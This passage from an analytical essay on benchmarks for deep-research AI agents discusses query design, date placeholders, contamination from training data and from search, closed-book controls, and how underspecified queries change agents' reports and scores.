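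Placeholders keep a query's wording current, but its difficulty can still change with the date. Suppose a query asks for the size of a market in {{current_year}}. An agent can find sales figures for most of the year if the query is run in December, but only a forecast if it is run in January, when a careful agent might report last year's figures instead. Two laboratories that run the same query a month apart could therefore be giving their agents rather different tasks.

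Filling in a placeholder leaves the rest of the query unchanged, so the four vehicle brands stay the same even if a new competitor overtakes all of them. Some queries stay current without a placeholder. One compares six music streaming services "as of now", and another concerns compliance problems from the past one to two years.

### The criticism of earlier benchmarks

Wang and colleagues contrast the art-history query with examples from two benchmarks whose names differ only by a space. One of them, Deep Research Bench, by Bosse and colleagues (2025), includes the question "How many IM and GM account closures did chess.com report for 2024?" IM and GM stand for International Master and Grandmaster, the two highest chess titles. Wang and colleagues object that the question is tied to a past year, requires little reasoning and doesn't need a long answer.

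These are fair objections to using the question as a test of report writing. It fails because its answer will never change and takes little analysis. But the question is clear, and a grader needs only one number to check the answer.

The example from DeepResearch Bench, the benchmark by Du and colleagues, has the opposite problem. It begins "Write a paper to discuss the influence of AI interaction on interpersonal relations" and adds only that AI may change how and why people relate to each other. Wang and colleagues criticize its ambiguous scope and its lack of a stated audience or requirements for content and format. "Write a paper" partly specifies the format, but it could mean a review of two hundred psychology studies or a philosophical essay with five references. The query fails the test that the electric vehicle query passes, because a therapist and a software designer would need different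 facts.

Du and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they screened their tasks for clarity. Their results offer a little evidence. On their scale, a score of 50 means a report is as good as a reference report. The four deep research agents they tested scored between 46.3 and 49.3 for following instructions, but between 35.4 and 48.5 for depth. The range for following instructions may be narrow because short queries contain few instructions to break, or because all four agents follow instructions well, as agents also did on DailyReport, where the queries were clear.

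One example shows that queries in DeepResearch Bench can be underspecified, but Wang and colleagues don't count how many of the 100 are.

### What the public release contains

The dataset page offers two ways to load the queries. In the default mode, Wang and colleagues have already filled in the dates, so the electric vehicle query is about 2025 whenever the test is run. Researchers have to select the real-time mode to have the current date filled in instead.

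Wang and colleagues argue that static or time-bounded queries may become outdated or leak into training data as models develop, which is one reason they rejected the chess.com question. The electric vehicle query has had the same weakness in the default mode since the end of 2025. It still takes far more searching and analysis than the chess.com question, but many of the figures may be in a newer model's training data.

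Six of the nine published examples have a similar problem because they cover a period that ends in 2025, such as the COVID-19 vaccine market from 2021 to 2025 or AI tools that banks launched from 2023 to 2025. These periods had not ended when the preprint appeared in October 2025, so agents had to search for the latest developments. The periods have now ended. Some of these years may be filled-in placeholders, as in the electric vehicle query, in which case the real-time mode would extend the period. But a query about the vaccine market from 2021 to 2027 would be a different question, with two more years to cover.

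A good argument for fixed dates is that they make tests easier to compare. *ScholarGym* lists LiveResearchBench among the benchmarks that suffer from relying on the live web, and notes that verification is costly and noisy when there is no fixed correct answer. With fixed dates, two laboratories give their agents the same words and ask about the same year, even if the web has changed between tests. Either mode can be useful, but a score means little unless the researchers report which one they used and when they ran the test.

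The released dataset is also smaller than the benchmark described in the paper. The dataset page lists 80 queries with 543 checklist items, almost seven per query, but the preprint, the project page and Wang and colleagues' ICLR abstract all list 100 queries. Wang and colleagues said in a footnote to the preprint that publishing the full dataset depended on institutional approval. They later commented on the paper's Hugging Face page that they had "fully released" it, without mentioning the other 20 queries. Withholding some queries would be a sensible defense against contamination, but they do not give this as a reason.

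Leaving out the 20 unavailable queries could change the ranking. Suppose one agent scores 10 points higher on those 20 than on the 80 public queries, while its rival scores the same on both sets. Leaving out the 20 would shift the gap between them by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The top four systems on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard average between 72.3 and 73.7, so a shift of this size could reverse their order. Anyone who tests a new agent on the public queries should rerun the older agents on them instead of copying their published scores.

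Because the checklists are public, they may end up in training data, and an agent could find them during a test. This seems less harmful than the leak of GAIA's answers, because most checklist items repeat what the query already requires. An agent that knows it must report a growth rate still has to find the rate.

### Agents that helped to write their own test

OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research generated the clarification questions and were later among the 17 systems tested. This could give them an advantage. The experts removed the ambiguities that these two agents' questions raised, but may have missed others that would lead a Claude or Grok model to misinterpret a query. The refined queries may also emphasize what the two agents tend to include anyway, such as market size in dollars.

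o3 Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research had no obvious advantage from helping to refine the queries. In Wang and colleagues' results, o3 Deep Research averaged 62.9 and Gemini Deep Research 66.4, both below the mean of 66.8 for all 17 systems. Any advantage would most likely appear in coverage, because the checklists come directly from the refined queries. o3 Deep Research came third in coverage with 85.0, and Gemini Deep Research came seventh with 75.8. These figures can't rule out a small effect, because both systems might have scored lower on queries refined without their help.

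GPT-5 was even more involved, since it wrote the first version of every checklist, served as one of the two LLM judges and took the test itself. The three systems with the highest averages all run on GPT-5: Open Deep Research, GPT-5 with web search, and DeerFlow+. The coverage scores suggest that GPT-5's checklists didn't give these systems their lead. Open Deep Research scored only 65.3 on coverage and DeerFlow+ only 61.6, well behind several systems that run on other models. These two systems' high averages come mainly from presentation and from attaching citations to claims. GPT-5 wrote no query-specific checklist for either criterion, although it did help judge both.

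Wang and colleagues say they used two agents to write the clarification questions because a single one might be biased or overlook something. Experts also reviewed every question before changing a query, and human annotators checked GPT-5's checklists. These are reasonable precautions against bad queries, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether helping to refine the queries gave the two agents an advantage in the test. Their ICLR slides present the refinement of queries through "human-AI interaction" as a feature of the benchmark. One could check for an advantage directly by refining the same drafts with questions from agents that are not being tested, then seeing whether the scores of o3 Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research fall relative to the others.

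## Testing whether a query can be answered without searching

Wang and colleagues wanted queries that a model can't answer from parametric knowledge alone. The simplest way to check a query is to give it to the same model twice, once with search and once in a closed-book run. If S is the score with search and C is the closed-book score, retrieval adds

gain = S − C.

A high C means that the query mostly tests memory, because a model without tools can't have looked anything up. It doesn't prove that the question was in the training data, since the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed it.

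*AgentHop* (2026) includes this control. Its questions have short answers that an agent finds by following citations from one scientific paper to another.

| Model | Closed-book | With tools | Gain | Gain as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% | 38.1 points | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 64.8% | 33.1 points | 48% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 82.5% | 33.9 points | 66% |

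With tools, GPT-5.3 codex is 26 points ahead of DeepSeek-chat, but it was already 30 points ahead without them, so its higher final score doesn't show that it searches better. The gain from tools can also mislead, because a model that starts at 48.6% can gain at most 51.4 points. The last column corrects for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, (S − C)/(100 − C), and GPT-5.3 codex is again well ahead. Comparing agents requires scores both with and without tools, because the final score includes answers the model already knew as well as those it found by searching.

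### How much search agents already know

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the control to BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Six models had four attempts at each question without tools, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Questions that are hard to look up can still be fairly easy to answer from memory. BrowseComp's question writers had checked that a few simple searches wouldn't reveal the answers, but MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools.

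Allowing four attempts makes a model appear to answer more questions from memory than it would in an ordinary run. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance p of success on every attempt at every question, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.445, so p ≈ 0.14. If it always solved some questions and never solved the others, it would also score 44.5% on a single attempt. Its true score on one attempt is between 14% and 44.5%.

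Search added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored much lower without search (20.4%) but gained 49.4 points with it. The two models' final scores were only three points apart, so a leaderboard of final scores would not show how much of each score came from search.

In a second experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* let agents search a stored set of documents after removing every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower score to the agents' habit of guessing from memory and using search to confirm the guess. More than half of the agents' search queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning. When they did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

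Scores may also have fallen because some of the remaining documents were likely to mislead and because agents dropped guesses they found no support for, as a careful researcher should. The search records are better evidence of dependence on memory than the scores are.

### Short questions about recent facts

A question can keep memory out of the test by depending on facts that are newer than the model. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) compared questions about knowledge from before and after models' training cutoffs. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates such questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil). The program compares an earlier snapshot G₀ with a later one G₁ and collects two kinds of change:

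- Δ⁺ = G₁ \ G₀, the triples that appear only in the later snapshot
- Δ° = cases where (s, r, o₁) is in G₀ and (s, r, o₂) is in G₁, with o₁ ≠ o₂, so the object has changed

It then writes questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest use a single triple, such as which country will host ICLR 2026. Harder ones combine constraints until only one answer fits, such as the footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. The hardest make a constraint vaguer, such as "a Saudi Arabian club" instead of Al Nassr, and add another step. A database query confirms that each question has exactly one answer.

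One batch of 300 questions comes from changes between May and August 2025, which the tested models could not have seen in training. Another 300 come from changes between September and December 2021, which they probably had seen. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, the scores were:

| Batch | Closed-book | With standard retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20.9% | 52.8% | 31.9 points |
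| 2025 | 7.0% | 26.6% | 19.6 points |

The closed-book score fell by 13.9 points, as one would expect if the model remembered the older facts. But the score with retrieval fell by 26.2 points, almost twice as much, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. *LiveSearchBench* acknowledges that the 2025 questions may happen to be harder, and suggests that few pages exist about new and obscure entities. It also describes retrieval as more beneficial on the 2025 batch, which is true only in relative terms. Retrieval multiplied the score by 3.8 in 2025 and by 2.5 in 2021, but it added more points in 2021.

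A new triple isn't necessarily a new fact, because editors often add old information to Wikidata. Cristiano Ronaldo, the answer to the football question, joined Al Nassr more than two years before the 2025 snapshots. Old facts in new triples, along with lucky guesses, may be one reason closed-book scores on the 2025 batch are above zero. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and an answer had to match the expected string exactly.

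*LiveBrowseComp* checks more carefully that its questions depend on recent facts. Annotators wrote 335 questions based on six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Each question needs at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark's construction. Reviewers searched for older pages and rejected a question if these could replace all the recent ones. The team also dropped widely reported events, which models may learn about within days through updates, and answers that could change within the 90 days, such as box-office totals.

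A question can require recent evidence even if its answer is old and will never change. One question starts with a software flaw published in 2026 and leads to a similar, earlier flaw in an email marketing tool, identified by a severity score 0.7 points higher. The answer is the year of the earlier flaw, 2020.

All the models scored below 2% on these questions without tools. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), which suggests the new questions aren't simply harder to research. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions.

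The rankings of 11 models on BrowseComp agreed less closely with their rankings on the new questions (a rank correlation of 0.74) than with their rankings on BrowseComp-ZH (0.87). With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance. The near-zero closed-book scores are much stronger evidence that the design works.

That protection is temporary, because models trained after May 2026 may have learned the facts behind these questions. Anyone who reuses the questions should repeat the closed-book run first.

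### Reports written from memory

A model that scores low on short-answer questions without searching won't necessarily score low on reports. It gets no credit for a short question if it can't recall the name being asked for, but a report can satisfy many criteria without containing any recent facts.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without web search on 50 report-writing tasks. Experts made the tasks by rewriting questions from Humanity's Last Exam as requests for reports and removing anything that revealed the answer. An LLM judge scored five aspects of each report's quality from 1 to 10. A separate system checked each report's claims against its sources and scored information integrity (roughly, whether the sources support the claims) and information sufficiency (whether the report has enough good sources).

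| Model | Search | Request fulfillment | Analytical soundness | Information integrity | Information sufficiency | Mean of all seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 5.54 | 6.21 | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 5.50 | 6.05 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 5.08 | 5.70 | 2.27 | 4.22 | 5.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.92 | 7.62 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 5.03 | 5.32 | 1.14 | 3.90 | 5.32 |
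| Qwen3-235B | On | 4.22 | 4.44 | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.50 |

The whole gain came from the two information scores. For GPT-5.2, they raised the mean by 0.78 points, while the five quality scores lowered it by 0.05. Without search, a model can cite only the sources it remembers, so it is bound to do badly when a system checks its claims against those sources. On these tasks, search improved how well the reports were documented but did little or nothing for their argument.

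Han, Kim and colleagues suggest that outside material can make a report's argument less clear. Search may also have had little to add because Humanity's Last Exam mostly covers settled academic knowledge. Repeating the comparison on time-sensitive tasks would help decide between these explanations. If search improved the quality scores there, the choice of tasks would be the more likely cause.

In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with answers of about 250 words. They used a language model to extract 21,400 questions and their rubrics from published survey articles in 75 fields. On the test questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68.8% of the rubric without search and 68.5% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 64.3% to 69.2% with search. The best deep research agent, Perplexity's, reached 75.3%, 6.5 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro without search.

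These rubrics may reward answering from memory, because about 39% of the items came from a model that saw the question but not the survey article. Those items reflect what a language model already expects a good answer to contain. Items that require citing a particular paper should reward searching, but they make up only 8.3% of the total. Perplexity's agent fell short of full coverage on 89.3% of them.

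When Yifei and colleagues removed the word limit on a smaller set of questions, the gap between Perplexity's agent and closed-book Gemini grew from 6.3 to 17.8 points. The agent's answers grew to an average of 1,431 words, while Gemini's stayed at about 240. A short limit may keep an agent from reporting much of what it found, but a longer answer also has more chances to satisfy a rubric, whether or not its content came from searching.

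*SciLENS* (2026) reports the opposite for scientific synthesis, where its agent's performance collapsed across the benchmarks without retrieval. The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model, which has probably memorized much less than GPT-5.2. A closed-book score therefore depends on the model as well as the query. To find out whether a query needs search, benchmark writers should test it without retrieval on the strongest model they can get, because a weak model may fail on a query that others can answer from memory.

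### Filtering out tasks that need no search

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed-book test, in which a model works without tools, to select report-writing tasks. A language model generated 50 fictional people with different jobs and backgrounds, then wrote four tasks for each. One filter kept the tasks that appeared to need current information and in-depth research from several sources. A model then attempted the remaining tasks closed-book, and a separate evaluator graded the results on accuracy, depth, timeliness, professionalism and structure. The researchers removed tasks with high grades. The two filters reduced the 200 tasks to 155, and the researchers used expert rankings to choose 100 of these. MiroMind applied a similar closed-book test to the headline-based queries in *MiroEval*.

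This closed-book test works well for removing queries that a model can answer completely from memory, but it is less informative about the queries that remain. A query may remain because the model lacks a single figure, even though it could write nine-tenths of the report, or because the closed-book report was badly organized, which search wouldn't fix. Publishing the closed-book score for each remaining query would be more useful than reporting only pass or fail.

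Seven experts with PhDs also reviewed the 155 tasks, and at least four of them approved 80% of the tasks as genuine deep research. They judged whether a task called for several rounds of searching, which doesn't measure what a model can do without searching.

As with LiveResearchBench's fixed-date queries, a task that passes the filter today may fail it next year. *DeepResearchEval* gives the example of a request to review investments in AI computing in 2025. A model trained at the end of 2026 could have read dozens of such reviews.

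### When agents find the answers online

A closed-book run can't reveal search-time contamination, because the agent has no way to find the benchmark's answers with its tools switched off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this problem on six sets of medical questions, distinguishing three levels of leakage:

| Leak | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
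|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that points to a benchmark or exam site | Matching web addresses against patterns, such as dataset names and sites like Hugging Face or Quizlet |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | Dividing the length of the longest text shared by page and question by the length of the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the correct answer | Having an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page |

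Human checks suggest the judge is fairly reliable. On one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false alarms. On another, 94.85% of the leaks it reported were real.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and reasoning are visible. The share of questions with an explicit answer leak ranged from about 1% on MedXpertQA to 24% on MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical entrance exam questions copied on many websites. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before a leak and 79% of the time one turn later. The difference somewhat overstates the effect of the leak, because turns without an answer counted as wrong.

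Wang, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how leaks change the chance of reaching the right answer at each turn t, given that the agent hasn't reached it yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t)).

Here h₀(t) is the chance without any leaks, and each x switches from 0 to 1 once the agent encounters that level of leak. The hazard ratio exp(β) is the factor by which the leak multiplies the chance. For explicit answers, it ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks. For metadata, it was below 1 on five of them, so finding a link to a benchmark did not usually help. This may be because agents search longer on difficult questions and so come across more of these links.

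Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% where it encountered no leak. Only three of those questions had an explicit answer leak, so these leaks could have added at most 2 percentage points (3/149). The 20.8% is also based on just 77 questions, so its standard error is nearly 5 points.

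The estimate from MedMCQA is more reliable because that set has over 2,000 questions. The published counts imply that the agent answered about 85% of questions correctly when no answer leaked, compared with 87% overall. If the leaked questions were otherwise about as hard as the rest, leaks added between two and three percentage points. Search added 15 points in total, so most of the benefit apparently came from legitimate research.

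Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. But it scored 97% without search, which left little room for leaks to raise its score. With search, it scored 99%.

These figures don't apply directly to reports, which have no single answer to copy. The closest equivalent would be an agent finding another agent's report on the same query, which could supply most of the content. Researchers who publish their agents' reports may create this problem for later tests.

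### What a new date prevents

Wang and colleagues use placeholders in LiveResearchBench to update the date in a query, which prevents some of these problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types, according to which remedies fail to remove it. These types show what a new date would do for LiveResearchBench's query on the US electric vehicle market.

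Updating the date in a query keeps a model from reusing a memorized answer. The model may have memorized last year's query, checklist and best report, but none of them contains this year's sales. If its training ended before the events in question, the model also can't already know the outcome.

A model may still be able to answer much of a query about a recent date from its training data. Much of a good report on electric vehicles explains how subsidies work, how the market developed and why batteries are expensive, and all of this may already be in the training data. The type of question may also be familiar. If the training data includes a market worth $100 billion in 2024 that was growing by 20% a year, the model can estimate $144 billion for 2026 without searching. A judge who has only the report and a checklist may well accept that number.

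No change of date can rule out leaks during the test, because an agent can search whatever is online that day. Angulo and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for such leaks in every run, since a benchmark's writers can't know which pages somebody else's agent will open. They audited 41 documents, including evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five types of contamination.

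### Counting the time-sensitive items

How well a query resists training contamination depends on how much of the report has to be current. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that every task in LiveResearchBench requires real-time search, but later in the paper they say only that "many" do.

Even a task that requires searching may need little current material. Of the six published checklist questions for the art-history query, only one refers to the present. Another requires citations and references, which a model can't supply reliably from memory. The other four, on subject, regions, influences and artists, concern material that textbooks have covered for decades.

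A closed-book report could therefore satisfy four of the six questions, or 67%. Open Deep Research, the top system overall, scored slightly lower for coverage across all the queries. Four may be an underestimate, because a model can recall a real book such as Gombrich's *The Story of Art* for its references, and a recently trained model can discuss the art of the 2020s. But the question about artists may be too demanding for any report, with or without search.

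A simple measure would make this visible. Call a checklist item time-sensitive if the content needed to satisfy it changes between the training cutoff of the newest model in the test and the date of the test. The share of time-sensitive items is then

T = (number of time-sensitive items) / (number of items).

The date in the art-history query makes one of the six items time-sensitive and doesn't change the rest of the report, so T = 1/6, or about 17%. The question about references doesn't count because it requires searching but not new information. T would be much higher for the electric vehicle query, since sales, market shares and prices change every year.

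Annotators could estimate T by reading the checklist, but it would be more reliable to take a good report from before the training cutoff and grade it against the checklist with today's date filled in. The time-sensitive items are the ones that the report used to satisfy and now fails.

T is most useful alongside the closed-book score C. If both are low, the query needs search now but may stop needing it once models have been trained on the material. If C is low and T is high, the query will need search for longer, because the required facts keep changing. If both are high, something is probably wrong with the grading, since a model without search shouldn't be able to satisfy items about events after its training. The judge may be accepting invented or extrapolated figures.

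Benchmark writers could also report coverage separately for time-sensitive items. Suppose one agent satisfies the four art-history questions that need no search, and another satisfies two of those four plus the questions about the date and the references. Both score 67%, but only the second has shown that it can find current information.

### The case for settled questions

A benchmark with only time-sensitive queries would leave out much of what people want to know. Topic understanding was the most common type of request in the survey behind LiveResearchBench, and many topics in history or science change slowly. Yifei and colleagues extracted questions from survey articles, and these were largely about established research. Annotators with PhD-level expertise still rated 96% of the questions they checked as at least slightly likely to reflect researchers' needs.

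The tests that best prevent an agent from answering from memory can also be the least realistic. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves out widely reported events, although these are surely among the things people ask about most. It also leaves out totals that change over time, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find the current figure and notice that an older one is out of date.

People also have good reasons to want a search on a settled question. A student writing about Islamic architecture needs sources that a teacher can check, even if the model can answer well without searching. The higher information scores that search produced in *DEER* would matter a great deal to that student.

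A fair benchmark can therefore include the art-history query, as long as graders check the sources and don't treat broad coverage as proof of research. The closed-book score shows how much of the coverage may have come from memory. Graders shouldn't subtract it when judging how useful the report is, because an accurate paragraph on Song dynasty painting is just as useful to a reader whether the model remembered it or looked it up, provided the citation supports it.

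## Experiments that remove scope, audience or format from a query

Wang and colleagues added details to the LiveResearchBench queries because they expected agents to interpret vague queries in different ways. Wen and colleagues tested the value of such details in an experiment called UNDERSPEC-DR, where they deleted details from good queries and looked at how the reports changed. They removed scope, terminology and preferences, the three kinds of information that researchers in their logs had most often left out of a first query.

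### Three kinds of removal

Wen and colleagues took 500 random questions from ResearchQA, about 287 questions on scientific literature from ScholarQA-Bench, and all 100 queries from DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote up to four altered versions of each. To hide terminology, for example, it changed "selective COX-2 inhibitors" to "selective enzyme inhibitors" in a question about painkillers.

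| What the rewriting removes | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: limits on time, place, population or field | 274 | 129 | 74 |
| Terminology: precise terms, replaced by generic words | 238 | 126 | 45 |
| Preferences: format, depth, audience and criteria | 27 | 65 | 58 |
| All of these | 499 | 287 | 100 |

A query has a stripped version only if the original included the kind of information being removed, so the number of versions also measures how many of a benchmark's queries included it. In DeepResearch Bench, 26 of the 100 queries had no scope limits to remove, and 42 expressed no preference about format, depth, audience or criteria. These counts partly support Wang and colleagues' complaint that the benchmark's queries often lack these details, although not every query needs them.

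The two lead authors checked all the altered queries, rewording 6% to sound more natural and 8% to hide the terminology properly. They also tested whether such queries resemble real ones. They applied the same rewriting to the final queries in their logs, paired each result with the first query the researcher had typed, and asked GPT-4o which one a machine had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

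Three agents then researched the complete and altered queries, with at most 15 tool calls each. DR Tulu and Tongyi Deep Research are fairly small models trained for deep research, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report against the complete query, even if the agent had seen only an altered one. The mean change in score is

Δ = E_q [S(a(q_r); q) − S(a(q); q)],

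where q is the complete query, q_r is the version without information of kind r, a(·) is the agent's report, and S(a; q) is the report's score on the rubric for q. The average covers only the queries that contained that kind of information.

### What each omission costs

The mean scores below are converted to a scale of 0 to 100. "n.s." marks scores that did not differ significantly from the scores for the complete versions of the same queries.

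| Benchmark | Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | No terminology | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 (n.s.) | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| | Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 (n.s.) | 43.1 (n.s.) | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 (n.s.) | 48.9 (n.s.) | 49.6 (n.s.) | 37.7 |
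| | Tongyi | 43.8 | 41.4 (n.s.) | 35.7 | 39.5 (n.s.) | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 (n.s.) | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| | Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing everything lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%. Removing scope caused a significant drop in seven of the nine cases, as did removing terminology, but removing preferences did so in only four. On DeepResearch Bench, average scores fell by roughly 7 to 10 points without terminology, 3 to 5 without scope, and less than 2 without preferences. These differences are approximate because each column covers a different set of queries.

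The effect of removing a detail from a query depends on whether the remaining words still lead to the same subject. When a ResearchQA question about nebulized tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms in nets, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But removing the severity from a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema did not lower the score, because the report discussed severe cases anyway.

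The small drop in scores after removing preferences is weak evidence that benchmark writers can leave out the audience and format. Only 27 ResearchQA questions contained preferences, so even DR Tulu's drop of about 10 points there was not significant. The experiment also removed format, depth, audience and criteria together, so their separate effects are unknown. An agent loses points for ignoring the reader only if the rubric has an item about the reader, and the printed checklist for LiveResearchBench's art-history query has none.

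Another possible reason is that models can guess conventional formats. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even when the prompt left it out. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveler about the weather.

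The reverse experiment on short questions supports the same conclusion. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that models answer underspecified questions better when the questions are rewritten to be specific.

The shorter queries did not make the agents' citations noticeably worse. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. It was about 50% for DR Tulu and 70% for GPT-5.4. The changes ranged from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, and none were significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that vague queries lead to reports on the wrong subject but not to more hallucination. They seem to be right that there was no large increase in hallucination, but they could have missed a fall of a few points in citation precision, which also doesn't cover claims without citations.

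This is a problem for benchmarks that rely heavily on citation checks. A well-sourced report on coughing up blood would score well on them, even if the user is a surgeon who wanted to know about tonsillectomies.

### How agents respond to missing information

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to altered queries into three groups. An agent could ask the user for clarification, state an assumption and continue, or proceed without any sign that it had noticed a gap. GPT-5.4 mini did the sorting and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192. For queries with all three kinds of information removed, the shares across the three benchmarks were:

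| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 may have scored lower because some of its runs ended in a clarifying question instead of a report. This happened in 18.1% of ResearchQA runs. If the judge gave those runs no credit, they would account for about 11 of the 39.5 points it lost (0.181 × 61.0). A user might well have preferred the question to a long report on the wrong subject.

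In three of the four conditions, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports that showed no awareness of the omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents overlook mild omissions, which do little harm, and notice serious ones. If so, the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. A stated assumption also lets the reader see at once that the agent misunderstood, a benefit the rubric doesn't measure.

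With all three kinds of information removed, the agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new pages, but did not take more of their search terms from the pages they had already retrieved. A larger share of the terms did not appear in the user's query, the earlier searches or the retrieved pages, which suggests the agents drew more on parametric knowledge.

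Part of this shift occurs because a shorter query contains fewer words to reuse. Searching broadly is also sensible when the question is broad. But if agents fill gaps in a query from memory, vague wording makes the test depend more on what each model learned in training, which a fair query is supposed to prevent.

### Grading against a query the agent never saw

The judge grades every report against the complete query, so some loss is inevitable. Nobody could expect an agent to focus on tonsillectomies when the query doesn't mention them. The report on coughing up blood may have been a good response to the query DR Tulu received.

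One could separate the two explanations by also grading the report against a rubric for the altered query. The change in score then splits into two parts:

S(a(q_r); q) − S(a(q); q) = [S(a(q_r); q_r) − S(a(q); q)] + [S(a(q_r); q) − S(a(q_r); q_r)].

The first bracket is the change in how well the agent did the task it was given. The second is the points lost by grading the report on a different task. If the tranexamic acid report scored 0.80 on a rubric for the altered query, only about 0.03 of its loss of 0.42 would come from worse research. Wen and colleagues do not report such scores, so their results measure how far a vague query leads agents away from what the user wanted. That matters to users, but it doesn't show that the agents researched badly.

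A lower score also doesn't measure how much the models disagree. All three agents could take the tranexamic acid question to be about coughing up blood, lose half their points and still agree completely. With the complete query, they could earn equal scores by satisfying different parts of the rubric.

Most people use a benchmark to rank agents, and vague queries hardly changed the ranking. Three benchmarks and four kinds of alteration give 12 rankings to compare with those for complete queries. The order of the agents stayed the same in ten, and in the other two the agents that changed places were less than one point apart.

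The gaps between the agents changed more than their order. When Wen and colleagues removed all these details from the queries, the gap between the best and worst agent shrank from 23 to 12 points on ResearchQA but grew from 9 to 17 on ScholarQA-Bench. They conclude that agents with higher scores on complete queries generally lose more, but on ScholarQA-Bench GPT-5.4 had the highest score and lost the least. Three agents are too few to show that vague wording generally leaves rankings unchanged, especially when leading systems are only a point or two apart, as on LiveResearchBench.

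### Changing one fact about the user

Wen and colleagues' experiment does not show how much the audience matters on its own. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer with a method called DRaligned, which changes a single fact about the user. One task is to plan a two-week backpacking trip through Southeast Asia for a computer science student from Suzhou. The two versions of the query differ only in the last sentence, which is either "Also, I am male" or "Also, I am female".

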